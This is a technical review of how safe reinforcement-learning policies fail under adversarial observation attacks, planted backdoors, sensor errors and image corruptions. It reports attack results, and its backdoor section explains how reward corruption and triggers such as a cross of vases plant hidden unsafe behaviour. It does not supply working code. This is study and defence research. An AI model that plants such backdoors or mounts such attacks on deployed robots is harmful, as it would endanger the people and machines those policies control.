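The stand-in policy chooses an action from the false observation, the dynamics model predicts where that action would lead from the true observation, and the score rates the result. The attacker does this without testing any candidates on the real policy, which then receives the perturbed observation.

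Fan and colleagues attacked one undefended policy per task at three perturbation limits each, with 50 runs per condition:

| Task | Range of $\epsilon$ | Cost without attack | Cost at smallest $\epsilon$ | Cost at largest $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 0.05–0.20 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 124.8 |
| Car-Run | 0.05–0.20 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 256.6 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.01–0.05 | 0.2 | 27.2 | 54.8 |
| Drone-Run | 0.05–0.20 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 256.1 |
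| MetaDrive | 0.003–0.007 | 0.01 | 7.7 | 11.9 |

On Car-Run and Drone-Run, a cost of 256 in runs of at most 300 steps means violations on at least 85% of steps. MetaDrive is the clearest example of an attack that would be hard to detect from reward. Its return was 256.5 without an attack and 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 at the three limits. Drone-Run is a weaker example, because the attack lowered its return at every limit.

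In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack caused more cost than both baselines with equal access, which were uniform random noise within the limit and noise that moved each coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in a random direction. In seven conditions, including all three on MetaDrive, it also beat the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, which could use the real policy's critics. It lost to random noise on Car-Run at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and on Drone-Run at 0.05 and 0.10.

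### Where the attack gets its strength

Fan and colleagues tested whether the constraint score matters by shuffling the labels "safe recording" and "learner" before fitting it, so that the score could not capture the difference between them. This control used the real policy's gradients instead of the stand-in's. The table gives costs at $\epsilon = 0.10$, with the complete attack from the main experiments in the last column.

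| Task | Uniform noise | Shuffled score, real gradients | Proper score, real gradients | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 39.1 | 52.8 | 100.7 | 96.8 |
| Car-Run | 34.0 | 49.8 | 70.2 | 58.5 |
| Drone-Circle | 11.7 | 14.9 | 68.8 | 43.2 |
| Drone-Run | 128.8 | 83.9 | 267.1 | 65.6 |

The proper score did better than the shuffled one on every task, so it contains information about safety. The stand-in policy is probably why the attack did worse than noise on Drone-Run. With the real policy's gradients, the same kind of score produced a cost of 267, four times that of the complete attack (last two columns), so the score was good enough. On Car-Circle, the stand-in worked almost as well as the real policy.

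A simpler attacker could skip the learner and push the robot away from anything seen in the recordings. Fan and colleagues tried three scores for doing this. At $\epsilon = 0.10$, the best produced costs of 62.6 on Car-Circle, 17.8 on Drone-Circle and 32.3 on Car-Run, where it did no better than uniform noise.

The attacker can learn from one policy's recordings and attack another policy. A test of this used 11 pairings of independently trained policies at three limits each, for 33 conditions. The median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the target's own recordings, and the attack beat random noise in 25 conditions. With the target's own recordings, it beat random noise in only 19 (58%). In the main experiment, it did so in nine of the 12 Bullet conditions (75%), so that experiment may somewhat overstate how well the attack works.

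Some of the failures occurred on Car-Run, where violations are so rare that the attack could not infer a constraint from the targets' own recordings. With recordings from another policy, the attack raised the cost from 4.9 to 102.4 in one case and from 0 to 129.8 in another. Fan and colleagues conclude that an attacker can switch recordings when the inference fails, but the attacker would first have to notice the failure, which is difficult without knowing the true costs. They did not test recordings from a different task or a robot with different dynamics, though they did use a version of the attack to drive a real robot car off its track.

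### Why the Drone-Circle totals mislead

In the main results, the average cost rises with $\epsilon$ on every task, but Fan and colleagues plot Drone-Circle only up to $\epsilon = 0.05$, where the cost is 54.8. At $\epsilon = 0.10$ it falls to 43.2 because more runs end early, although the violation rate per step keeps rising.

The violation rates give an estimate of how much shorter the runs became. A cost of 54.8 in at most 300 steps implies a violation rate of at least 0.183 at $\epsilon = 0.05$. The rate was 0.264 at $\epsilon = 0.20$, so it was between 0.183 and 0.264 at $\epsilon = 0.10$, where a cost of 43.2 would take between 164 and 236 steps to accumulate.

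### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that stays hidden until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears. A user can end up with a backdoored policy by downloading a trained one, paying someone else to train one, or training one in a simulator that the attacker has altered.

*Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2024) describes backdoors planted by corrupting between 0.5% and 2% of training steps. The backdoors have two kinds of trigger. An active trigger is a false sensor reading, here an acceleration of 5. A passive trigger is an ordinary situation, such as coming within 0.3 units of a hazard, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the robot after training.

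The attacker plants the backdoor by corrupting the reward. The robot loses 50 points when it enters a trigger state, then earns reward for following the reversed safety rule while it stays there, and gains 50 points if it violates the original rule. Seeking out trigger states could expose the backdoor, so the initial penalty discourages the robot from doing so. In the stronger version, the attacker also replaces the robot's actions with harmful ones during the corrupted steps.

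With 2% of steps corrupted, the stronger active backdoor caused violations on four Safety Gym tasks in 50% to 98% of runs when the trigger was present, and violations still occurred in 11% to 30% of runs without it. The backdoor was not well hidden, because a policy that fails in 30% of ordinary runs should not pass a safety test.

*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process. The attacker first trains a safe policy with a constrained algorithm and an unsafe one with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. A third policy then learns from both. When the trigger is present, the training loss pulls the third policy's actions towards those of the unsafe policy and pushes them away from those of the safe one. Otherwise the loss does the reverse. The trigger is a cross formed by five vases, which are normally placed at random. It appears in roughly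 one in every $n$ training runs.

Their measures resemble those of Liu and colleagues but take the budget into account. A backdoor is effective if the trigger raises the average cost above the budget, here 25. It is stealthy if the cost stays within the budget without the trigger and the trigger doesn't lower the reward. The experiments covered three robots, three constrained algorithms and five values of $n$ from 5 to 25. The backdoor was both effective and stealthy in 40 of the 45 combinations. All five failures occurred when the trigger was rare, at $n = 20$ or 25.

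Some of the successes mean little because the test compares average costs and ignores how much costs vary. In one Point-Goal case, the average cost was 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it, while costs varied between runs by about 30. Others are convincing, such as Car-Goal with the constrained algorithm RCPO and $n = 5$, where the trigger raised the cost from 16.7 to 46.8 and the reward from 16.9 to 26.6. An RCPO policy trained without the backdoor had a cost of 20.1 whether or not the vases were arranged in a cross, so the arrangement alone did not raise the cost.

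That control shows how a backdoor differs from an attack on an honestly trained policy. The attacks earlier in this section exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training and need a new calculation at every step to find them. The vases have no effect on an honestly trained policy, but they make the backdoored one act unsafely without further calculation. A trigger also doesn't have to be small, so a test that tries every perturbation within $\epsilon$ of normal observations could miss it.

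A trigger can also leave the robot's observations accurate. Guo and colleagues physically move the vases, and the robot sees them correctly. A passive trigger doesn't falsify observations either. Only the active trigger, which uses a false acceleration reading, is an observation perturbation in the sense used for the other attacks.

This limits the available defences. Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing sensor readings with a model's predictions, which might catch a false acceleration but not a passive trigger planted through the reward alone. They also suggest checking during training whether the rewards match the observed states, but someone who downloads a finished policy cannot do this. Guo and colleagues argue that existing backdoor defences for reinforcement learning, which target attacks on reward, do not apply to their attack.

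## Sensor noise and corrupted perception on physical systems

Most observation errors on real machines come from causes such as sensor jitter, calibration drift and late messages, not from attackers. The harm depends on both the size of an error and how long it lasts. A controller that acts many times a second partly averages out errors that change at every step, but a persistent error takes the machine to the wrong speed or place and keeps it there. On a small robot car, random noise did no measurable harm to a constrained policy, while a deliberate attack of the same size usually drove the car off its track. There is little other evidence from hardware, partly because most tests of constrained policies take place in laboratories with near-perfect sensing.

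### Kinds of sensor error

Let $s_t$ be the true value of some quantity at step $t$. The common errors are:

| Error | What the policy receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | $s_t + n_t$, with a new random $n_t$ each step | Jitter in a wheel-speed sensor |
| Noise linked over time | $s_t + n_t$, where $n_t$ stays close to $n_{t-1}$ | Slow wobble in an estimate of tilt |
| Constant bias | $s_t + b$ | A speedometer set for the wrong wheel size |
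| Drift | $s_t + b_t$, where $b_t$ gradually moves away from zero | A position computed by adding up small movements |
| Delay | $s_{t-d}$ | Slow image processing |
| Dropout | Zero, for one or more steps | A lost message |
| Stuck value | An old value, repeated | A frozen sensor |

Real machines often have several perception problems at once. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists noise in the depth image, drift in the motion estimates and random delays for outdoor drones. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) describes benchmark settings that simulate Gaussian noise, delay, dropout and stuck values.

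A perturbation limit $\epsilon$ covers some of these errors better than others. Noise and bias fit within it if they are small enough, but drift can eventually exceed any fixed limit. The error from a delay depends on how fast the true value is changing. A dropout causes an error as large as the lost reading, so a test with $\epsilon = 0.10$ does not show what a car will do when its speed reading falls from 1.5 to zero.

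### A speed reading that is 5% low

The speed limit in the Run tasks is 1.5. If a controller holds its measured speed at exactly 1.5 but the sensor reads 5% low, the true speed settles at $1.5/0.95 = 1.579$, and every step incurs cost until the fault ends.

Now replace the bias with independent noise of the same size, uniform between −0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the controller corrects a tenth of the measured gap at each step:

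$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\left(1.5 - (v_t + n_t)\right).$$

The true speed then varies around 1.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.010, less than a quarter of the noise's 0.043. The car is rarely more than 1% or 2% too fast, but any speed above the limit incurs the full cost, so it still incurs the cost on about half of its steps. Lowering the target speed to 1.47 reduces this to roughly one step in a thousand. That margin is too small for the 5% bias, which would still put the true speed above the limit, at 1.547.

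Noise that is correlated over time falls between these two cases. If each error is 0.99 times the previous one plus a small new draw, with the same overall spread as before, the controller has time to follow each error before it fades. The standard deviation of the true speed rises to 0.041. If the errors are normally distributed, the car exceeds the speed limit on about 23% of steps, even with the target at 1.47.

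A delay has no effect while the speed is steady. But if the car is gaining 0.02 per step and the reading is two steps old, a controller that stops accelerating when the reading reaches 1.47 does so at a true speed of 1.51. A dropout is worse, because a single reading of zero makes the controller above add 0.147 to the speed in one step, and the car then needs 16 steps to get back under the limit.

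Neural-network policies may respond less evenly, which can turn zero-mean noise into a bias. Suppose a car accelerates twice as hard for a given shortfall as it brakes for an equal excess. Under the uniform noise above, it settles about 0.013 over its target, where the acceleration and braking balance.

### Persistent errors in robots

Robot builders have found that training with independent noise does not prepare a policy for persistent errors. *HuB* (2025), a project on humanoid balance, reports that the noise in real inertial sensors is strongly correlated over time, which uniform noise does not capture. Its training perturbs the robot's orientation with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, a standard model of time-correlated noise, and recomputes all the other observations from the perturbed orientation so that the errors are consistent with one another, as they would be on the robot.

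*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) uses simulation to study robot policies trained on human demonstrations, with zero-mean noise added to an object's reported position during training. At any single step, these policies gave the reported position only partial weight and relied on the robot's own state for the rest. This protection weakened when the reported position had a constant offset throughout a run. All 15 policies that passed the study's checks followed the offset more than that partial weight implied, and eight followed it completely. This may be because the robot's own state begins to agree with the false position as the robot moves towards it.

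In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance. The robot's estimate of its own position drifts, and a policy that relies on the estimate makes the robot step sideways to correct errors that do not exist. Shehata continued training one such policy with observation noise that included drift and lasting offsets. With the original policy, the robot finished the dance only on a foam mat with a person steadying it. With the retrained policy, it danced unsupported on a hard floor for 22 seconds before falling, and visibly reacted less to the drift.

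In simulation, the retrained policy scored lower, with a reward of 35.4 compared with 40.3, because it had learned to follow the position estimate less closely. The comparison has weaknesses, since the floors differed and the second policy had 10,000 more training iterations, so Shehata treats differences between versions as qualitative. Later versions, which trained without the drift noise, could dance for 9.7 minutes but finished about 1.5 metres from where they started.

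None of these policies had a separate safety cost. For a constrained policy, a drifting position estimate would matter most near a boundary, as in the Circle tasks.

### Random noise in simulation

Undefended policies differ widely in how well they tolerate independent noise. In the tests by Fan and colleagues described earlier, uniform noise with $\epsilon = 0.10$ gave average costs of 129 on Drone-Run, 39 on Car-Circle, 34 on Car-Run and 12 on Drone-Circle. Without noise, the average cost was less than 1 on each task. A run lasts at most 300 steps, so the Drone-Run policy broke its limits on at least 43% of steps, and the Car-Circle policy on at least 13%.

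These averages are rough. Under random noise, the same undefended Car-Circle policy had an average cost of 48 rather than 39 in Fan and colleagues' tests of defences.

The size of the noise relative to the safety limit explains only part of the variation in cost. An error of 0.10 is about 7% of the speed limit on the Run tasks, but less than 2% of the distance from the centre to the boundary on the Circle tasks. This is consistent with the high cost on Drone-Run, but doesn't explain why Car-Circle had a slightly higher cost than Car-Run. The noise also disturbs every other reading, and the policies probably differ in how sharply and how evenly they react.

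Liu and colleagues' 2022 experiments used smaller limits of 0.025 and 0.05, but random noise still made four of six undefended policies exceed their cost budgets. A constrained policy can therefore fail under ordinary sensor noise, though the next two systems tolerated it much better.

### A hybrid car's battery and speed readings

Yan and Sun chose the two inputs of their simulated hybrid-car controller, battery charge and speed, because both are uncertain in practice. A car cannot measure its battery's charge directly, so it estimates the charge from voltage, current and internal resistance, which vary with temperature and driving conditions. The controller plans for a reference speed from a map service or a standard test cycle, and the actual speed differs from it.

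They trained one version of the controller without perturbations, three on perturbed observations, and three with smoothness regularisation, which penalises changes in the policy's action when its observation changes. The table gives average fuel use and the cost of letting the battery's charge leave its allowed range, with $\epsilon = 0.015$ as before.

| Training | Fuel without perturbation | Cost without perturbation | Cost under uniform noise | Cost under maximum-reward attack |
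|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 334 g | 3.83 | 3.85 | 10.31 |
| With random noise | 345 g | 1.61 | 1.55 | 6.02 |
| With maximum-cost attack | 342 g | 2.68 | 2.56 | 6.17 |
| With maximum-reward attack | 341 g | 1.57 | 1.55 | 3.43 |
| Smoothness, action-difference attack | 324 g | 30.14 | 29.62 | 43.77 |
| Smoothness, maximum-cost attack | 316 g | 23.82 | 23.54 | 35.26 |
| Smoothness, maximum-reward attack | 1,114 g | 201.15 | 201.07 | 203.16 |

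Uniform noise changed the average cost by less than 5% for all seven controllers, far less than the variation between runs. This is probably because the battery's charge depends on the sum of all the power that has flowed in and out, so small random errors in engine power largely cancel. The cost is also graded, so a charge slightly outside the range adds little, whereas a car slightly over the speed limit on Car-Run incurs the full cost of 1.

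The maximum-reward attack raised the cost of every controller, though only slightly for the one that had failed to learn the task. The attack may act much like a bias here. If the controller saves fuel whenever the battery appears fuller than it is, the attack would probably push the charge reading in the same direction at almost every step. A temperature-related error in the charge estimate would also last for many steps, so the uniform-noise results probably understate the risk from real sensors. Yan and Sun did not test a constant bias.

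The perturbation to the speed input may also have been very small. If the controller takes speed in metres per second, an error of 0.015 is about 0.05 km/h. The same error in battery charge is much more significant, at 1.5 percentage points, if charge is expressed as a fraction of a full battery.

Yan and Sun conclude that six of the seven methods solve the problem. That overrates two of the controllers trained with smoothness regularisation, whose costs without any perturbation were six to eight times the undefended controller's. Their lower fuel use probably came from running the battery outside its allowed range. Controllers trained on perturbed observations had lower average costs than the undefended controller and used 2% to 3% more fuel. The improvement in cost is uncertain, however, because there were four seeds and the undefended controller's cost had a standard deviation of 3.5.

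### A robot car on a real track

Fan and colleagues tested noise and attacks on a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot, as it drove around an indoor track. The policy sets the throttle and steering from 130 numbers. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, produces 128 of them from the camera picture. The other two are the measured forward speed and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning). The researchers trained the policy on the robot itself with PPO-Lagrangian and kept the autoencoder fixed.

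The reward and cost of each step are

$$r_t = \min\{1,\, v_t/0.36\} - 10\,e_t, \qquad c_t = \mathbf{1}\left[\,v_t > 0.36 \;\text{ or }\; |\omega_t| > 0.85\,\right],$$

where $v_t$ is the speed in metres per second and $\omega_t$ is the yaw rate in radians per second. The term $e_t$ is 1 when an operator marks the car as having left the track, which ends the attempt. Each attempt, or segment, lasts up to 300 steps.

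So that an early exit does not lower the total, Fan and colleagues also count the steps that the car did not drive:

$$\text{segment cost} = \frac{\text{steps over a limit} + \text{steps not driven after an exit}}{300}.$$

Under the main attack, the car leaves the track after a median of 93 steps. Leaving at that point gives a segment cost of at least $207/300 = 69\%$, even if the car broke no limit before leaving. High segment costs therefore mostly reflect how early the car left the track.

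The unattacked policy stayed within its 5% budget, which applied only to speeding. Its cost was 9.0% because the researchers also counted violations of a yaw limit, which they added when scoring the runs and set at a level that the unattacked policy exceeded on 5% of steps.

At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the results were:

| Perturbation | Access to the real policy | Segments with an exit | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
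| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Uniform random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Action-difference, by policy distribution | None | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Action-difference, by size of change | None | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Demonstration-guided | None | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Cost critic | Critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Demonstration-guided | Gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Action-difference, by size of change | Gradients | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |

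The demonstration-guided attack, which searches using models learned from recorded driving, including a stand-in for the policy, forced the car off the track in 17 of 19 segments without access to the policy itself. The action-difference attacks were much less effective when they used the same stand-in. With the real policy's gradients, they were as harmful as the demonstration-guided attack, so choosing a target related to safety mattered mainly when the attacker had to guess how the policy would react.

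Five segments are too few to rule out harm from random noise. Even if noise caused an exit in 45% of segments, five segments would show no exits 5% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from a second test at $\epsilon = 0.2$, where two kinds of random noise caused no exits in nine segments and the cost stayed between 7.9% and 9.0%. At the same limit, the demonstration-guided attack that uses the policy's gradients caused exits in all nine of its segments, half of them within 35 steps.

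Random noise is at a particular disadvantage when the observation has many coordinates. Suppose the steering depends on a sum of $n$ coordinates with equal weights. An attack can push every coordinate in the harmful direction and change the sum by $n\epsilon$. Uniform noise typically changes it by only $\epsilon\sqrt{n/3}$, because most of the errors cancel. The attack's effect is larger by a factor of

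$$\frac{n\epsilon}{\epsilon\sqrt{n/3}} = \sqrt{3n},$$

which is about 20 for the robot's 130 inputs, compared with 4.6 for the seven state dimensions of the simulated car. A real policy is not a simple sum, but the calculation suggests why the robot could ignore noise that would have caused violations in simulation. New noise at every step also averages out over time. Nobody tested the robot with a constant bias in its speed reading, which would do neither.

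The robot experiment doesn't show that safety can fail while reward stays high. Fan and colleagues report costs and exits for the robot but no rewards, and the rewards must have fallen sharply. The car can earn up to 300 over a full segment, but at most $93 - 10 = 83$ if it exits after 93 steps. The reward also stops rising at 0.36 metres per second, where the speed cost begins, so the car gains almost nothing from speeding, whereas on Car-Run going faster always earns more reward.

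Fan and colleagues ran the tests in four sessions over two days and did not alternate between attacks, so conditions could have changed between sets of runs. The main attack still had a higher average cost than the two weaker attacks in all four comparisons made within a single session. But the evidence comes from one robot running one policy on one track.

The attack also changed the 130 numbers that enter the policy, not the camera image, so an attacker would need to interfere with the robot's software between the autoencoder and the policy. It is unclear whether a real scene, a sticker, or a light shone at the camera could produce the same 128 numbers.

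### Other tests on real machines

Very few studies have varied sensor error on a real machine running a constrained policy, and even fewer have also measured cost and reward separately. Several studies measure both, but they test other differences between simulation and reality.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) tested constrained policies on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Policies trained across many simulators with varied physics, a common way to prepare for the real world, met the cost budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines. Policies trained with an extra cost wherever the simulators disagreed about the next state stayed within the budget on both. On the Go1, these policies lost no more reward in the move from simulation to hardware than the others did.

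The experiment was about errors in the simulated physics, and its design kept sensor error small. Motion-capture cameras tracked the race car, and As and colleagues chose to limit the Go1's joint angles because its joint sensors are accurate. They also trained the race car with a cost budget of zero, but its real cost still exceeded the limit because the training algorithm could not reach zero cost. Tightening the budget may therefore also be an unreliable way to allow for sensor errors.

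Drone experiments also rely on motion capture. *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a constrained and an unconstrained policy on a small Crazyflie drone hovering with limits on its tilt and heading. Over five flights, the constrained policy averaged 47.8 violations against an allowance of 50, while the unconstrained policy averaged 242.2. The constrained policy had almost no allowance left for sensor errors, but the drone got its position and orientation mainly from motion capture. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) adds Gaussian noise to a Crazyflie's observations during training, but the real flights also used motion capture, so they were a weak test of that noise.

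*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports flight performance and intrusions into obstacles separately. When the researchers moved the policy from its training simulator to a more realistic one, the average deepest intrusion rose from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. They suspect that unmodelled noise and a different low-level controller caused the increase, and suggest enlarging the obstacles during training. In one test, a real drone with motion capture and inertial sensors reached all 12 of its goals and intruded on an obstacle once, by up to 8 cm.

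Work on walking robots has mostly used constraints for other purposes. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) demonstrates constrained policies on six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, and *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) does so on a four-legged robot called Solo. According to As and colleagues, *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* used constraints mainly to shape the robots' gait and checked them largely in simulation. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) counts violations on a real robot and reports 10.04 per second for the learned policy alone. Most of them were violations of torque limits, and the study does not link them to sensor error.

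In *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024) ran the teams' controllers from the 2023 competition in an ideal simulator, not on physical robots, and added several kinds of sensor error one at a time. Noisy observations had little effect because most teams filtered their readings. Losing track of the puck lowered success much more. A filter can average out noise, but it must estimate the puck's position when no reading arrives.

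The competition scored safety separately from success, giving penalty points for violations such as leaving the table area or exceeding joint limits. One team had the third-best success score but 920 penalty points, well over the 500 allowed for a deployable controller. However, the tests of individual faults reported only success rates, so we don't know whether losing track of the puck also made the robots less safe. On the real robots, sensing, computing and acting took about 40 milliseconds in total, or two control steps. Liu, Günster and colleagues warn that this delay can make motions that were reasonable in simulation unsafe, and they added a separate safety layer to protect the robots.

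When robots rely on their own sensors, it is hard to tell how much of a failure the sensors caused. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the distance a drone drifts while recovering differs more between simulation and reality than any other measure, and attributes the gap mainly to an unreliable optical-flow sensor, which estimates motion from the passing ground. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), a Crazyflie with onboard distance sensors hit an obstacle. The same policy avoided the obstacle when the researchers restarted it in simulation from just before the collision. Something about the real flight had caused the crash, but it could have been sensor noise, imperfect motors, different flight dynamics or slightly different obstacle shapes.

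## Image corruptions and visual distractors

A policy that works from a camera relies on a neural network to infer where the goal and the hazards are from thousands of pixel values. Ordinary changes in a scene's appearance can disrupt this. In the clearest measurements so far, new colours, lighting and surface materials raised the safety cost of a simulated household robot by 34% to 73% on one task, while its success rate fell by only 3% to 7%. Earlier research on visual distractions measured only reward. It is still unclear whether the network's features stop encoding the hazards or the policy responds wrongly to hazards that the features still encode.

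### How a safe agent learns from images

*Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduced Safe SLAC, an early agent that learns from images to limit its cost. Its encoder, a convolutional neural network, compresses each image $x_t$ into a short list of features. The agent combines these with its previous latent state and last action to get a new latent state $z_t$, its running estimate of the situation. The policy then chooses an action based on $z_t$. The estimate has to carry information forward because a single image can miss relevant details, such as a hazard the robot has just turned away from.

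During training, a reward critic and a cost critic read the same latent state. The networks that produce it learn by minimising, over recorded runs, the sum of

$$-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}) - \log p(r_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}) - \log p(c_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}) + D_{\text{KL}}\left[q(z_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1}, z_t, a_t)\,\|\,p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right].$$

The first three terms are small when the latent state is enough to predict the image, the reward and the cost. The last term keeps each new latent state close to the one the model predicted before it received the image. Hogewind and colleagues added the cost term, the cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to an existing agent that handled only reward.

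After training, an image error affects the action through the latent state $z_t$. Using the cost critic as a safety check might not help, because it reads the same latent state and can miss the same hazard. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a planner for robots with cameras, has this weakness. It simulates sequences of actions and rejects any that are too likely to break a constraint according to a learned classifier. The classifier and the goal detector read the same 32-number latent state. If an obstacle is missing from those numbers, the planner can approve a path through it.

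Newer agents use world models more. These are learned simulators that predict the results of an action. *SafeDreamer* (2023) combines planning in a world model with a Lagrangian method. It achieved nearly zero final cost from images alone on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model to predict future safety costs while training a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that turns images and a written instruction into robot actions.

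Those Safety-Gymnasium tasks are fairly simple. In *HASARD*, a benchmark built on the video game Doom, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) point out that they all involve navigating a flat surface with hazards that stand still or follow fixed paths. Results are worse on other tasks. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained four algorithms on eight simulated tasks, and on five of them no algorithm learned anything useful from pixels. On the other three, every algorithm earned less reward from images than from direct state readings, and the constrained algorithms met their cost limit less reliably. A camera-based agent may therefore be near or over its cost limit before the image is perturbed.

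An experiment in HASARD suggests that confusing images during training reduce a constrained agent's reward more than they raise its cost. HASARD replaced the game's textures with one flat colour per type of object, and the agent earned 21% more reward at a similar cost. This is expected of a Lagrangian method, because extra violations during training raise the multiplier, which makes the agent more cautious and lowers its reward. If the images change after training, the multiplier no longer adjusts, and the extra violations can continue.

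### Where the image goes wrong

| Change | Effect on the image | Likely effect on the latent state |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Removes fine detail | Thin or distant obstacles drop out |
| Lighting | Shifts brightness and colour everywhere | Features leave the range covered in training |
| Fog or rain | Hides distant objects or covers parts of the view | Hazards register late |
| Camera shift | Moves everything in the picture | A lasting error in the direction of every object |
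| Moving background | Adds motion unrelated to the task | The model spends capacity on it or mistakes it for relevant motion |
| Small pixel changes | Alter every pixel slightly | Random changes mostly cancel, deliberate ones add up |

A better encoder could compensate for some of these changes but not others. Heavy blur or fog destroys information, so the robot can only slow down or rely on memory. A recoloured obstacle is still plainly visible, so the failure comes from what the encoder has learned. A knocked camera also leaves the information intact, but its error is the same in every frame, so it acts like the constant sensor bias discussed earlier.

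A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 values. By the earlier calculation for a simple sum of inputs, deliberately perturbing all of them has 192 times the effect of uniform noise of the same size, compared with about 20 times for the robot car's 130 inputs. Passing a test with random pixel noise is therefore probably weak evidence that a policy can resist deliberate attacks.

Each latent state depends on the previous one, so memory of earlier frames can help the agent cope with a single corrupted frame, but it can also cause an error to persist after the images return to normal.

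### Could a hazard vanish while the goal stays visible?

One possible reason for safety to fail before reward is that the features keep the goal and lose the hazard. This is a hypothesis, but the training objective gives some grounds for it. Suppose a violation occurs on 1% of steps. A model that ignores the image and always predicts a 1% chance of violation has an average cost loss of

$$-(0.01 \ln 0.01 + 0.99 \ln 0.99) \approx 0.056.$$

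Representing the hazard can reduce the cost loss by at most 0.056 per step, because perfect prediction would bring that loss to zero. If violations occurred on half of the steps, the reduction could be 0.69. A policy that becomes safer during training makes violations rarer, which weakens the signal further. Reward often arrives at every step, so it steadily trains the model to represent the goal. Training the model to reconstruct the image may not make it represent the hazard either, because an object 6 pixels across covers less than 1% of a 64-by-64 image.

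The argument depends on the task. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a small goal, the goal is just as easy to lose. A large wall also affects reward, because the robot cannot drive through it.

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) provides some evidence for a different kind of failure. It finds that models asked to judge robot camera images seldom overlook objects. More often, they describe the wall or the furniture correctly but fail to relate it to the position of the robot's body. These were general models answering questions, not constrained policies, but a policy could fail in the same way even if its features fully captured the hazard.

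One could test the hypothesis directly by freezing a trained agent and fitting two small networks to predict the positions of the hazard and the goal from its latent state. If the hypothesis is right, corrupting the images should degrade the estimate of the hazard's position much sooner than the estimate of the goal's. The studies below measure only behaviour, so they can test the hypothesis only indirectly.

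### Distractor benchmarks measured reward

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds three kinds of distraction to six standard simulated control tasks without changing their physics: background videos, changes to the colours of objects, and a moving camera. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the severity of the colour and camera changes, and background difficulty depends on the number of videos or on how strongly they blend into the scene.

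Agents trained on tasks without distractions coped best with colour changes. The best methods lost half their score at a colour setting of 0.6, a camera setting of 0.2, or a background blend of less than 0.1. A camera setting of 0.2 lets the viewing angles vary by up to 18 degrees and the distance range from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original. Combining the distractions did more harm than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Training with distractions helped against moving cameras and especially backgrounds, but hardly against colour changes.

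World models are also vulnerable to visual distractors. Dreamer belongs to the same family of agents as SafeDreamer, and according to *MInCo* (2025), moving backgrounds reduced its score on a running task from 746 to 100. The score of MInCo's own agent, designed to ignore such distractions, fell from 825 to 736.

None of these tasks has a safety cost, so lost reward could mean that the robot stood still or that it would have hit something. Recent work still uses the suite. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), for instance, tests agents on background videos kept out of training. VLA research has its own tests, but they often measure only task success. For example, Guo et al. (2026), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, report improvements of 10 to 13 percentage points across 17 kinds of perturbation.

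Agents can collide often in runs that count as successful. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examined six agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Under the usual setting, which lets agents slide along obstacles, between 38.5% and 56.8% of their successful runs included a collision. These runs had no added visual changes, so altered lighting could presumably increase collisions without lowering the success rate.

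### What visual change does to cost

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a Lagrangian method to train a VLA model to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. The robot incurs cost for five kinds of unsafe event, such as getting stuck in a corner, hitting something that has just left its view, or knocking over fragile items near its target. They then tested the model with different colours, lighting and materials. The table gives the success rate followed by the average cost per run.

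| Change | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.865 / 1.85 | 0.928 / 0.37 | 0.637 / 8.98 |
| Colour | 0.804 / 3.10 | 0.902 / 1.82 | 0.602 / 15.34 |
| Lighting | 0.833 / 2.49 | 0.928 / 0.69 | 0.605 / 8.52 |
| Material | 0.839 / 2.98 | 0.916 / 0.64 | 0.653 / 8.24 |
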